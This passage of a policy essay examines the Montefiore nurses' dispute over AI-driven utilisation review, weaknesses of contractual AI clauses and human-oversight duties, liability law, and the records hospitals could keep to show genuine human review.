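A dispute at Montefiore, a Bronx hospital group, shows that an AI clause may do little for nurses who lose their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified contracts on 11 February 2026, which the union said included protections against AI. On 28 May, Montefiore notified 12 nurses in writing that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days.

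The 12 nurses worked in utilisation review, reading patients' records and making the case to insurers for covering their care. According to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*, they started using a tool from the company Datavant after the strike and thought it was only for clearing the backlog, but they came to believe that it was replacing them. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a union official called the layoffs a violation of the new contract, and one of the 12, Marilyn Shuler, asked Montefiore to keep a licensed nurse on the final review.

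Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading." It described the technology as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process," according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. Montefiore's spokesperson didn't tell Truthdig whether the program uses AI, though Datavant's website calls it an AI platform. Shuler later wrote in Bronx Times that two doctors and AI software had replaced the nurses. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the nurses' work the software took over.

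The same arguments could arise over triage or rosters, though this dispute was about neither. A hospital can argue that a product falls outside the clause because it isn't AI or isn't clinical, or that a reorganisation caused the job losses rather than the software. A right to use clinical judgement also doesn't protect a nurse whose post has been cut.

A union that wants to protect human review could avoid these arguments by negotiating a clause that covers any software that recommends or makes decisions about patients or staffing, whatever the vendor calls it. The clause could also set a minimum number of reviewers per shift and forbid the hospital from cutting a reviewer's post until an independent audit shows that patients would be no less safe. Hospitals would probably resist the last condition because it would give the auditor a veto over their budgets.

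### Who gets the blame

Critics argue that a duty of human oversight can assign responsibility without improving safety. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that people often can't do the checking they require, and that having a human nominally in charge then makes it easier to justify using a flawed system.

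This could easily happen to the nurse in the earlier queue example, who gets nine cases an hour but has time for only eight. She reviews faster and accepts level 3 for a patient who is having a heart attack. The log contains her name and the word "accepted," so it looks like her mistake, although the hospital assigned her more cases than anyone could review properly.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the fault is in giving the duty to the reviewer alone. If the hospital must also provide time, training and authority, the same case becomes evidence against the hospital. Article 26 partly does this by requiring competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, although a nurse with no time to review hardly has support. A better rule would require the hospital to measure reviewers' workload and, when they can't keep up, to bring in more reviewers or stop using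 the software.

Training also has to preserve the skills the review depends on. The executive director of the Massachusetts Nurses Association told Truthdig that clinicians who use AI for triage early in their careers are at greater risk of losing their skills. She gave no data, but regular practice without the software would be an easy precaution.

The reply is convincing only if the hospital's duties are specific enough for an inspector or a court to check. Existing liability law gives reviewers partial protection. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but a nurse can still be sued or lose her licence. Under the Texas safe harbor law, a nurse who believes an assignment would make her breach her duty to patients can ask for a peer review of it, and the law then protects her from retaliation and from losing her licence over it. Other states could extend the idea to reviewers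 with too many cases.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured patient claim against the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence, which should make it harder to put all the blame on the last person who approved the software's output.

### Records that show compliance

A hospital should be able to show both what each reviewer did and whether it gave her the means to do it.

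| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The software's intended use, instructions and legal classification, with reasons | Which rules apply, and whether the hospital uses the product as the supplier intended |
| Each reviewer's training, powers and hours set aside for review | Competence, authority and time |
| When each trigger fired, when the reviewer opened the case and when she answered | Whether she could answer within the safe time |
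| Her own judgement, the evidence she found, the recommendation and the final decision | Whether the review was a real check |
| Overrides of untriggered recommendations | Whether staff could use their judgement in every case |
| Required, planned and available nurse hours, and the nurse who made each assignment | Compliance with staffing rules, whatever the software recommended |
| Requests for help that nobody could meet | Whether the failure was the hospital's or the reviewer's |
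| Notices to patients, staff and unions, and minutes of meetings about the software | Compliance with duties to inform and consult |
| Injuries, reports to the supplier or regulator, and suspensions of the software | Whether the hospital acted on known dangers |

Reviewers should be able to see their own entries and add a note such as "five cases waiting, no bay free." In the EU, software that evaluates workers' performance is also on the high-risk list, so using the same data to rank reviewers could bring further legal duties.

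The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping a system's automatic logs. But an injured patient may sue years later, so the hospital should keep the review records for as long as it keeps the patient's medical records.
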